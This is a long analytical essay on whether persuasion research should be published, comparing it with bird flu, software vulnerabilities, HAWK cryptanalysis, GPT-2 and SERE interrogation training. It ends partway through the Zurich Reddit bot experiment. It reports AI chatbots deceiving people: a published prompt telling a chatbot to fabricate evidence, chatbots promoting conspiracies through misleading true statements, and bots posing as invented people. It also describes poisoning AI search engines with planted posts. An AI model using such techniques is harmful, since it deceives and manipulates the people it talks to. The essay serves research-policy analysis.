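The scammers who have described their work don't seem to have learned it from persuasion studies. But manipulators can look up published findings, and so can people trying to protect their targets. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to judge which side a publication helps more. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it in response to a debate that began in 2019, when OpenAI held back the largest versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

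The two sides in this framework are attackers and defenders. In persuasion, the attackers are people who would use a technique to manipulate others. The defenders are their targets, along with the regulators, banks and AI companies that could protect them. The framework covers only misuse, not the other benefits of open science, so a finding that slightly favours attackers may still be worth publishing.

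### What manipulators gain

Publishing a technique helps attackers little if they would have discovered it themselves or learned it from each other. Many manipulators already know the techniques that researchers study. Police found scam manuals near Manila that used small commitments, and political campaigns had tested misleading subject lines on their own mailing lists.

A reliable ranking of techniques is harder to get. The Levers study needed more than 42,000 participants, and none of the accounts of scam gangs describes a randomized comparison of scripts. Evidence is limited because firms and campaigns keep their results private.

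Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision about publishing they would want the whole field to make. Researchers sometimes argue that publishing does no harm because another team will soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every team could make it.

Attackers also have to understand and apply a finding, and how hard that is depends on what the researchers release. The elite debaters showed no clear gain from studying a persuasive AI, whereas someone with a tested prompt only has to paste it into a chatbot. Publishing prompts therefore probably helps people who use AI to persuade more than people who want to learn the technique themselves.

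The attackers who gain most are capable enough to apply a finding but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". In persuasion, these might include a small political consultancy or a scam gang with an AI specialist. A forced worker with a fixed script can't make much use of a study, and a large online retailer can run its own.

Research meant for defence can also help attackers. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, used a language model to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. They turned the results into a guide to misinformation strategies and which ones tend to occur together. Conspiracy theories, for example, often come with fabricated information and appeals to fear.

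The researchers then tested what an attacker could do with the guide. They had an AI write 2,000 false claims about recent events, some with the guide's help. Other AI models, playing American adults, rated how believable the claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rose from 2.68 without the guide to 2.94 with its most useful version. Fact-checked claims that had really circulated about the same events scored 3.13, so the guide closed more than half the gap between the AI's claims and existing misinformation. Guo and colleagues decided against showing so many deliberately persuasive falsehoods to people, so the effect on human readers is unknown. They release the prompts, the false claims and the labelled data only on request.

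### What defenders gain

Defenders benefit if publication prompts people to work on a solution. This has happened to some extent, although Orchinik and Rand (2026) say in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* that researchers have done little to develop or test protections against persuasive chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), one of the few teams to do so, built the experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* from the best prompt and 60 of the policy issues in the Levers study. Because the prompt was published, they didn't have to develop a strong persuader of their own.

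Publishing a technique helps its targets only if a defense exists. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that weaknesses in social life are often harder to fix than weaknesses in software. In their example, criminals used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the phone. The trick works because people recognize each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Persuasion exploits similarly useful habits, such as responding to evidence and kindness. Someone who gave these up would be harder to manipulate but would learn less and have fewer friends.

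Finally, the solution has to reach people, which is easiest if somebody can impose it centrally. This is possible for AI persuaders. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), GPT-4o talked to Americans about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When told to argue for the theory, it raised their belief by 11.9 points out of 100. When also told to use only accurate information, the increase was 4.6 points. An AI company could build such a rule into a model for all of its users. Nobody can do the same for human manipulators, so their targets have to learn to protect themselves.

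### Teaching people the trick

The best-studied way to teach targets to resist a manipulation technique is inoculation, which means warning them about the technique and showing them a weakened example of it. If inoculation works well, that is a strong argument for publication, because nobody can warn the public about a technique without describing it.

For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five 90-second videos, each on a different technique. One explained false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others. In six experiments with 6,464 Americans, people watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated invented social media posts, some of which used the technique and some of which were neutral.

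The researchers report the results as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. In the first five experiments, the effect on recognizing the technique ranged from 0.28 to 0.68. The effect on telling trustworthy from untrustworthy posts was smaller, from 0.10 to 0.32. For the video on emotional language, the two figures were 0.49 and 0.25. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who saw that video would outscore a random person who didn't about 64% of the time at recognizing the technique and 57% of the time at judging trustworthiness. A repeat of that experiment a year later found larger effects, of 0.67 and 0.44.

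The team also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds of one. Within a day, some of these viewers saw a headline and had to say which technique it used, if any. The researchers compared their answers with those of similar users who hadn't seen a video, collecting 22,632 answers in all. Viewers did about 5% better. The effect size, measured by Cohen's $h$ (the equivalent of $d$ for percentages), was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

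An $h$ of 0.09 is a difference of at most 4.5 percentage points, so one more person answered correctly for about every 22 who watched. At five cents a view, that is about $1.10 for each additional person who could recognize the technique the next day. This is cheap, but recognizing a technique when asked about it is easier than noticing it unprompted.

Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested this with the emotional-language video in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed where they could like or share posts, and the video appeared partway through. The video clearly reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when every post in the feed came from the researchers' emotional-language set ($d = 0.16$). The effect on sharing disappeared when the feed also contained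 invented posts that used other manipulation techniques.

Two of the experiments used real tweets, and the video made almost no difference there either. That result only partly counts against the video, because emotional tweets are often honest, and a viewer who had learned its lesson well would have no reason to avoid them.

The effects also fade. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed 11,759 people for about a month in five experiments. A written warning about a misleading climate petition had an effect size of 0.74 immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. For a game in which players spread made-up misinformation, the effect fell from 0.78 to 0.24 in nine days and was no longer statistically significant. The effects of videos could last a month. How long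 people stayed resistant depended mainly on how much of the lesson they remembered.

The written warning concerned a particular false claim rather than a technique. In Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues' *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (2026), AI-written warnings of this kind reduced American voters' belief in rumours about the 2024 election, both immediately and when the researchers contacted them again after the vote. A plain article worked about as well against the rumours as a chatbot. But whoever writes such a warning has to know the rumour beforehand, whereas a manipulator who has learned a technique can apply it to any subject.

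### More discerning or only more suspicious?

Suppose someone rates the believability of true claims at 5 out of 7 and false ones at 3. If training lowers the rating of false claims to 2.5 and doesn't change the rating of true ones, the person has become more discerning. If both ratings fall by half a point, the person believes false claims less but is no better at telling them from true ones. An experiment that includes only false or manipulative items can't distinguish these outcomes. The YouTube test had this weakness because every headline in it used a manipulation technique.

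Researchers disagree about which outcome is more common. Guo and colleagues cite a reanalysis of inoculation games, which found that players became more sceptical but no better at telling true information from false. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of research on health misinformation, describes a similar risk with fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation.

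The most favourable evidence comes from *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos made people more discerning without making them more suspicious overall. Two members of the research team, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, helped develop the YouTube videos, so an independent reanalysis would be useful. *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) raises serious concerns about an earlier, widely cited meta-analysis.

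Even if learning about a technique doesn't make people more suspicious, it may not help them judge what is true. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 7,286 participants in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify it. They became better at telling true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

Guo and colleagues found that teaching people the common strategies of misinformation helped them distinguish true claims from false ones only slightly, and only in some cases. Some of the 749 American participants got a lesson on these strategies, with a reminder that using one doesn't make a claim false. The gap between their ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider than that of participants who got no lesson, a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage was 0.42 points on unfamiliar topics and close to zero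 on familiar ones. The lesson didn't reduce belief in true claims. When participants who had the lesson explained their ratings of false claims, they mentioned one of its strategies only 4.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% for those who had no lesson, so most of them don't seem to have consciously looked for the techniques they had studied.

### Labels and warnings

All of these experiments used posts, headlines or short texts. Conversations with chatbots pose a different problem because, as *AI Watchdog* points out, they can mix manipulation with real help, and the person has to respond as they go along. Two studies from 2026 tested simpler warnings against persuasive chatbots.

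Orchinik and Rand had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48%. The reduction was 1.8 points out of 100 in the first experiment and a little over 3 in the second, where it was borderline statistically significant. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable further difference. The warning didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

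Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared a warning like this with identity labelling. They had 1,500 British participants talk to a chatbot that supported a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points.

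The label probably failed because at least 98% of participants in every group, including the unlabelled one, already knew they were talking to an AI. Labels don't seem to weaken written messages either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policy. The arguments moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between those attributed to an AI, those attributed to a human expert and those with no label.

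Labels may matter more when the manipulation depends on a false identity. People would presumably react more strongly to learning that a romantic partner was a chatbot than to learning that a chatbot had written a policy argument.

The warnings about intent might also work against human manipulators, because the idea behind them doesn't depend on AI. Both pairs of researchers draw on older theories that people resist persuasion once they recognize the attempt. However, neither experiment included human persuaders. People also read the warnings just before or during the conversation, while a scammer's target may have seen a leaflet months earlier and has no reason to connect it with someone who seems to be a new friend. Warnings have a downside if they halve the effect of honest arguments too, a problem Orchinik and Rand leave to future work.

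Neither warning required much knowledge of persuasion research. Orchinik and Rand's general warning takes less than a minute to read and doesn't identify which prompts work best. Ordinary people can therefore get most of the available protection from a headline finding, while the details mainly help researchers and attackers.

### Why a flood of facts is hard to resist

The inoculation videos cover techniques with visible signs, such as alarming words or a choice between two extremes. Information density has no such sign, because a persuader who gives many relevant facts looks just like a good teacher. Teaching people to spot it would also make them suspicious of good teachers.

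Checking the facts takes too long. The AI that beat the debaters made about 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, and checking them at two minutes each would take a listener 74 minutes. People also don't notice many of the errors on their own. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had made things up.

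Even a complete check might not be enough, because someone can mislead with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. A persuader might mention that a government once ran a secret medical experiment and leave out everything that makes a present-day plot unlikely. The researchers found that chatbots promoting conspiracy theories still raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment, in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

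Corrections worked well. In the first of these experiments, an AI told people in a second conversation that the chatbot had misled them, and rebutted its specific false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But this correction came immediately and drew on exact information about what the chatbot had claimed. People who have spoken to a dishonest salesperson rarely get a correction that is so prompt or so well informed.

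The technique is weaker and easier to resist when people use it instead of AI. The coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, which a listener could check in ten minutes, at about two minutes per claim.

### What the law covers

The law can protect people who never hear about a technique, but whether it does depends on who is persuading and for what purpose. The EU AI Act covers only AI systems, so people who use a manipulative technique without AI come under older laws, which may prohibit what they do with it.

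Salespeople face the strictest legal limits on persuasion. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to traders whatever technology they use. It bans them from falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon and from posing as private individuals. It also covers some paltering (misleading people with true statements), because it can treat accurate information as misleading if the overall presentation deceives the average consumer. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, whether a person or a chatbot carries them out.

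The European Commission consulted the public in 2025 on a Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law on issues such as dark patterns and addictive design. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The proposal would have no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopted it. An act about websites and apps would also do little to restrain salespeople on the phone.

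Political campaigners have much more freedom. Consumer law generally doesn't apply to them, because they aren't selling anything. The EU's Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisements to carry a label, the sponsor's name and, if personal data was used to target them, an explanation of the targeting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest it as a model for rules on persuasive chatbots, which it doesn't cover. In the United States, the Constitution protects most political speech, including much that is misleading. There is good reason for this freedom, since few people would want a government to decide which true facts a campaigner may leave out.

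Fraud is already a crime, however the fraudster learned to do it. People in scam compounds are hard to catch because they work abroad under false names, and a new offence of using a manipulative technique wouldn't make that easier.

### The balance for different techniques

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will cause more misuse than it prevents. They weren't writing about techniques that people could learn from AI, where the answer seems to depend on the technique.

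Publishing evidence about fake deadlines probably helps targets more than the salespeople who use them. Most dishonest salespeople already know the trick, a customer can recognize it in seconds, and consumer law already forbids it. The benefit is modest because people forget such lessons quickly.

Knowing about information density helps targets much less, but it also gives human manipulators little help. People who run chatbots are best placed to exploit it, especially if they can copy a tested prompt.

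The hardest cases to judge are short requests that get people to act, such as asking them to plan how they will do something. Manipulators can easily use this technique, but doctors and charities can too, so a general warning against it could do harm. None of the inoculation experiments tested whether knowing about the technique helps people resist it when a fraudster uses it.

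## How do other fields handle research that can be misused?

Virologists, programmers, cryptographers and AI developers have all had to decide whether to publish findings that could help someone do harm. Psychology offers a closer parallel to the worry about persuasion, because the US military and the CIA turned training for resisting interrogation into interrogation methods. Each field's rules depend on facts about its subject that may not hold for persuasion.

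### Bird flu

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year two teams made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered the virus's genes and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it could travel by air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin put a mutated bird flu gene into the virus behind the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

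In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the main findings without the details that would let someone repeat the bird flu experiments. It had never asked for this before. Opponents replied that laboratories monitoring bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for. The journals could have sent the full papers only to people with a good reason to see them, but nobody had a system for choosing those people. Export-control laws, which exempt published research, also made it harder to share unpublished details across borders.

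The board changed its mind in March 2012, after the researchers revised their papers. The new versions made it clearer, for instance, that no ferret had died after catching Fouchier's virus through the air. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both papers came out with their methods included by the end of June.

Redaction would have come very late in any case, because the viruses already existed, many people had read the drafts, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference months earlier. The US government responded, also in March 2012, with a policy of having its agencies check the projects they fund for dangerous experiments instead of waiting for a finished paper.

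The latest version, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), goes much further. Issued on 20 July, it bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. Two of the seven, making an agent spread more easily and changing which species it infects, describe the ferret experiments well. If a project only might have such a result, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

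As of early December 2026, the new system is still incomplete. Under the policy, the review body was due by mid-October, and agencies and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to finish their own rules and committees. An earlier suspension of funding for potentially dangerous work continues until the agencies' rules and the review system are in place.

The policy covers publication in much less detail. Journals "could consider" stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous work, and a project's safety plan may include warning publishers before submitting a paper. Most of the control comes before the experiment, when an agency can still refuse to fund it.

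That control doesn't apply to people who use their own money. Institutions without federal funding are only encouraged to follow the policy, and stopping all such research would take new legislation, according to the policy itself. A year earlier, the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) noted that no overarching federal law on laboratory safety carried enforceable penalties, although a narrower programme covers the possession of certain pathogens and toxins. Some infectious disease experts also fear that the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Their argument is close to the one that prevailed in 2012.

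### Software flaws

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to read other people's files. If the person who finds it publishes immediately, attackers can use it before the program's maker fixes it. If the finder only reports it privately, the maker may do nothing for years. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the maker, allows a fixed time for repairs, and then publishes whether or not the maker has finished.

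Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the update. When attackers are already using a flaw, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* cuts the 90 days to 7. In 2025 the team also began a trial in which it announces the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but not how the flaw works (Willis, 2025).

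This arrangement suits software because flaws are usually easy to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that many computers install it automatically. They contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key, which opens every door, from a single ordinary key. The only complete solution was to replace the whole system of locks.

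AI has made flaws much easier to find, but repairs still take human time. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. By 22 May 2026, according to the consultancy Luta Security, the company's Mythos Preview model had turned up 23,019 possible flaws. Anthropic had reported 1,596 of them to maintainers and knew of 97 repairs. (Anthropic calls the reported flaws "disclosed", which, as Openwall (2026) points out, means that it has told the maintainers, not the public.)

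By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew that 629 had been repaired. The share known to be repaired had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number with no known repair had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some maintainers had only just received their reports and Anthropic may not hear about every repair. But a fixed deadline works badly if maintainers can't keep up. Publishing on time exposes users to unrepaired flaws, while waiting gives attackers more time to find the same flaws with their own AI.

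Software flaws are also becoming harder to keep secret while they are being fixed. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a flaw called Dirty Frag in Linux, the operating system on most web servers. Hyunwoo Kim, who found it, agreed with the organizations that distribute Linux to keep it secret for five days. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. None of the distributors had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

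A patch shows where the mistake was, so an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. If AI can do this in the half hour mentioned in that article's title, holding back the details for the extra 30 days also protects those users much less than it used to.

### The HAWK signature scheme

Cryptographers publish their designs and invite everyone to attack them. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs stated the principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers trust a design that has survived years of public attack more than one that no outsider has examined.

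HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants schemes that even quantum computers couldn't break, and HAWK reached the third round of its competition in May 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography, then found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack exploits a previously unused symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK's keys.

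For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, which is a reduction by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{64}}{2^{38}} = 2^{26} \approx 67 \text{ million.}$$

HAWK-256 was only a practice target, and the versions meant for real use remained far too strong for anyone to break. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security, but Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that HAWK's whole appeal was its efficiency, and bigger keys would have removed most of it.

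Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July, with full technical details and code that anyone could run. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to the timeline in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026), and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records the withdrawal. By then they had had weeks to check the attack, so the decision was less sudden than it looked from outside.

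Publishing everything put no users at risk because nobody relied on HAWK. Secrecy also wouldn't have lasted long. The Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), part of a company that sells cryptographic assessments, reports that a draft by another researcher, dated 17 July, already described a weaker attack developed with GPT-5.6 by a different mathematical route.

Open publication also exposed a mistake. In June a group of human cryptographers had published a method they believed could break HAWK far more quickly, although they said they hadn't yet tested its assumptions. Saarinen spent two days building the method with AI help and found that one of the assumptions failed. If the group had shared its method only with HAWK's designers, fewer people could have noticed the mistake.

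But checking can take longer than discovery. Anthropic's other result, a faster attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, took Mythos Preview a week to find and two researchers nearly a month to verify. The HAWK result was easier to check because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered a key.

The custom of publishing everything works best before anyone depends on the design. It would work less well for a break in a cipher that already protects bank payments, and Anthropic leaves open how researchers should handle one.

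### GPT-2 and what followed

In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest version of GPT-2, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. The company called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term it took from computer security.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn against treating AI research like software vulnerabilities. A software maker can use a delay in publication to write a patch, but no single organization could fix the public's willingness to believe a fake review. OpenAI and its partners spent part of their own delay studying misuse and ways to detect machine-written text. That work could help websites, but it couldn't stop people from being fooled by the text they read.

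Other people could also build their own versions. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their model, partly to show that withholding GPT-2 was futile. A team at the University of Washington had built Grover, a similar model designed to write disinformation so that researchers could study it. They first sent the larger versions only to researchers who asked by email, then released them to everyone a few months later.

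Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, separate the choices of what to release, when, and to whom, which people tended to merge when arguing over GPT-2. They note that delaying release can help if people use the time to build defences, but that secrecy risks concentrating control over AI in a few wealthy companies and countries.

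When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean GPT-2 was less dangerous than the company had feared, or that the fake reviews it wrote were hard to recognize. Staged release depends on noticing harm at one stage before moving to the next, but OpenAI couldn't see what people did with a model on their own computers.

The practice soon changed. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let people use it over the internet, so the company could watch for misuse and close accounts. Most leading American developers now do the same with their strongest models and widen access in steps. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find and report software flaws while the model was still unreleased, as Cryptography Engineering noted in late July 2026.

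Other developers publish their models' weights, usually all at once, and nobody can take back a downloaded copy. One such model is the Llama that became much more persuasive in the Levers study, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

### Interrogation training

During the Korean War, Chinese and North Korean captors extracted false confessions from American airmen. The US military later built training courses, now called SERE (survival, evasion, resistance and escape), to help its personnel resist such treatment. In mock prison camps, instructors hood trainees, deprive them of sleep, slap them and force them to hold painful positions. For some years the Navy also waterboarded trainees, pouring water over their covered faces to make them feel that they were drowning.

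SERE training is a physical form of inoculation. It requires people who know how to deliver a weakened version of the attack, and after 11 September 2001 the US government turned to them for help interrogating prisoners.

In 2002 the CIA hired James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, psychologists who had worked in the Air Force's Survival, Evasion, Resistance and Escape (SERE) programme. They designed the CIA's "enhanced" interrogations and took part in some of them. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report, neither had worked as an interrogator before. The CIA waterboarded Abu Zubaydah, the first prisoner in its interrogation programme, at least 83 times in August 2002.

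The knowledge also reached military interrogators. SERE instructors trained staff from the prison at Guantánamo Bay, and in December 2002 a class there used a chart of coercive methods such as sleep deprivation and exposure. The New York Times later traced the chart to a 1957 article by Albert Biderman, who had studied how captors got false confessions from airmen in Korea. The two charts were identical except for the title, which in the original had described the methods as communist.

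Justice Department lawyers even cited the training's safety record in an August 2002 memo, noting that only 0.14% of the 26,829 people who went through Air Force SERE training between 1992 and 2001 had left for psychological reasons. But trainees, unlike prisoners, know that the course will end and that their captors are colleagues, so the record was poor evidence that the same methods would be safe in a real interrogation.

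The Senate committee concluded that the CIA's methods were not effective for getting intelligence, which the CIA disputed. The methods came from captors in Korea who wanted confessions and didn't much care whether they were true, so they were an odd choice for getting accurate information. Borrowed techniques can do great harm even if they don't achieve what the borrower wants.

Meanwhile, the American Psychological Association (APA) had decided, through a task force in 2005, that its members could ethically assist with national security interrogations. Six of the task force's nine voting members had links to the military or intelligence agencies. In 2014 the APA hired a lawyer, David Hoffman, to investigate. His 2015 report found that APA officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep its ethics rules loose enough to suit the department, partly to please a major employer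 of psychologists. He didn't find that the APA officials had known about the CIA's programme, but concluded that they had good reason to suspect abuse and had avoided finding out more.

A month later, the APA's council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. Several people Hoffman had criticized rejected his findings, and some sued for defamation in 2017.

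The new rule restricted what psychologists do but did not restrict publication. Withholding research would probably have achieved little, because Biderman's article had been public for 45 years and the SERE instructors knew the methods from practice. The main change in 2002 was that the government wanted to use the methods and its lawyers had given permission. A professional ban also has limits, since the APA's ethics committee couldn't discipline Mitchell, who resigned from the association in 2006, or Jessen, who had never joined.

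This is the closest precedent for people using defensive knowledge of influence to do harm, but it involved prisoners, who couldn't leave. A salesperson or scammer usually has to keep the target willing to talk, so they can't use most of the techniques the interrogators borrowed.

### How persuasion compares

The last row of the table describes people using a persuasion technique without AI.

| Field | Can anyone fix the weakness? | How fast? | What does misuse still need after publication? | Does anyone control access? | Is misuse visible? |
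|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Sometimes, with vaccines or drugs | Months to decades | A laboratory, materials and trained staff | Partly, through funding and laboratory rules | An outbreak is, but its origin may not be |
| Software | Usually | Days to months | A working attack, which AI can help write | Only until publication | Often, after a delay |
| Cryptography | Yes, by replacing the scheme | A day for an unused candidate, years for a standard | Enough computing power | Only until publication | Often not, since eavesdropping leaves few traces |
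| AI models | Partly, with training and filters | Days to months, but never for every downloaded copy | A computer and a prompt | The developer, unless it releases the weights | To the developer, on its own servers |
| Interrogation | Only partly, with training | Weeks per trainee | A captive and someone's permission | Governments and employers | Rarely, until someone investigates |
| Persuasion by people | Only partly, with warnings or checks | Minutes to teach, but people forget within weeks | A willing listener and, for some techniques, practice | Almost nobody | Lost money is, but the technique seldom is |

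Software is the most misleading comparison for fixing the weakness, because no company can patch people's susceptibility to manipulation. Pathogens are a better match, because defence also depends on protecting people one at a time. But a good vaccine can last for years, while the effects of inoculation against manipulation shrink within weeks.

The software comparison does hold where an organization controls the setting. A bank that delays large transfers to new accounts gives customers some protection from scammers even if they don't understand the trick, much as an automatic update protects someone who has never heard of the flaw it fixes.

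The resources needed to misuse published research vary more among persuasion techniques than between some fields. A salesperson can copy a fake deadline in one sentence, without the equipment a virologist needs. Information density is harder to copy because it takes speed that the elite debaters lacked. Without a chatbot to supply that speed, the technique is more like the published attack on full-size HAWK, which nobody can carry out.

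Restricting access, as some AI developers do with their models, could work for a persuasion reward model, which its owner can keep on a server, but not for a technique that somebody has learned. Interrogation is a better analogy for learned techniques because employers and professional bodies can forbid a technique that everyone knows. That might restrain a financial adviser who could lose a licence, but not the operators of a scam compound, who don't have one. Controlling research funds, as the US government does for pathogens, would also miss much of the optimization, because online shops and political campaigns pay for their own A/B tests.

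Misuse of persuasion techniques can stay hidden, as it can in cryptography and interrogation. A fraud victim eventually notices the missing money but may never know which part of the conversation persuaded them, and a voter may not realize that anyone used a technique. If researchers published a persuasion technique in stages and saw no misuse after six months, they would know little more about its misuse than OpenAI knew about GPT-2's. Senate investigators needed access to classified documents to establish much of what happened to the SERE methods, and nobody has comparable access to the scripts of sales firms, campaigns and scam gangs.

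## What should persuasion researchers publish, and what should they hold back?

Each persuasion research team decides for itself what to release, because the field has nothing like the software industry's disclosure deadlines or the US policy on dangerous pathogens. Recent teams have made quite different choices.

### What recent studies released

For the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues published their aggregated data, their analysis code and the full list of political issues. They also printed every persuasion prompt, including one that told a chatbot to make up evidence whenever that might persuade better than the truth. They described the reward model in enough detail that a competent engineer with similar data could build another. They kept the raw conversations private to protect the participants. They didn't mention the reward model itself in their data statement.

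The 2026 debater study came with its data, code, prompts, measures calculated from the conversations, and 24 example transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, supported the work, and its policy forbids sharing the other transcripts with third parties. Besides privacy, Hackenburg and colleagues worry that transcripts labeled with participants' changes of opinion could help someone train a persuasion model. The Levers team trained one using 56,283 conversations, about three times the 18,978 that the debater study produced.

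Withholding transcripts makes a study's conclusions harder to check. The main explanation for the AI's victory depends on how many fact-checkable claims it made, and software counted them. Other researchers can rerun the statistics using those counts, but apart from the 24 examples, they can't read the conversations to check the counts or look for something else the AI was doing.

Other teams have been more cautious about prompts. Guo and colleagues share the prompts from their misinformation study only on request. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) went further in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, although they manipulated AI search engines rather than people. These engines answer a question and cite web pages in support. When the team invented a concept and posted about it on ordinary publishing sites, eight of ten search engines cited the posts within a week. The team also paid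 a marketing firm $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The firm published 13 posts, and the Chinese chatbot Doubao cited one within an hour.

Liu and colleagues published these measurements and identified the sites that AI search engines cite most, but they won't release their article templates or any tools that would make misuse easier. They argue that manipulators can already buy this service and that defenders need the measurements to judge how serious the problem is. They reported their findings to all ten search platforms, and six acknowledged the report.

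Persuasion researchers could publish their measurements and hold back their tools. If they find an especially effective prompt, they could also warn AI companies, so that the companies could train their models to refuse it.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A fierce dispute over publishing persuasion research began on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,500 AI-written comments there.

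*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. For each post, AI models drafted 16 replies, another model picked one through a tournament, and the researchers posted it from one of their accounts after a random delay. Some replies were generic. Others used an AI's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier writing. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

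The bots also posed as invented people, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

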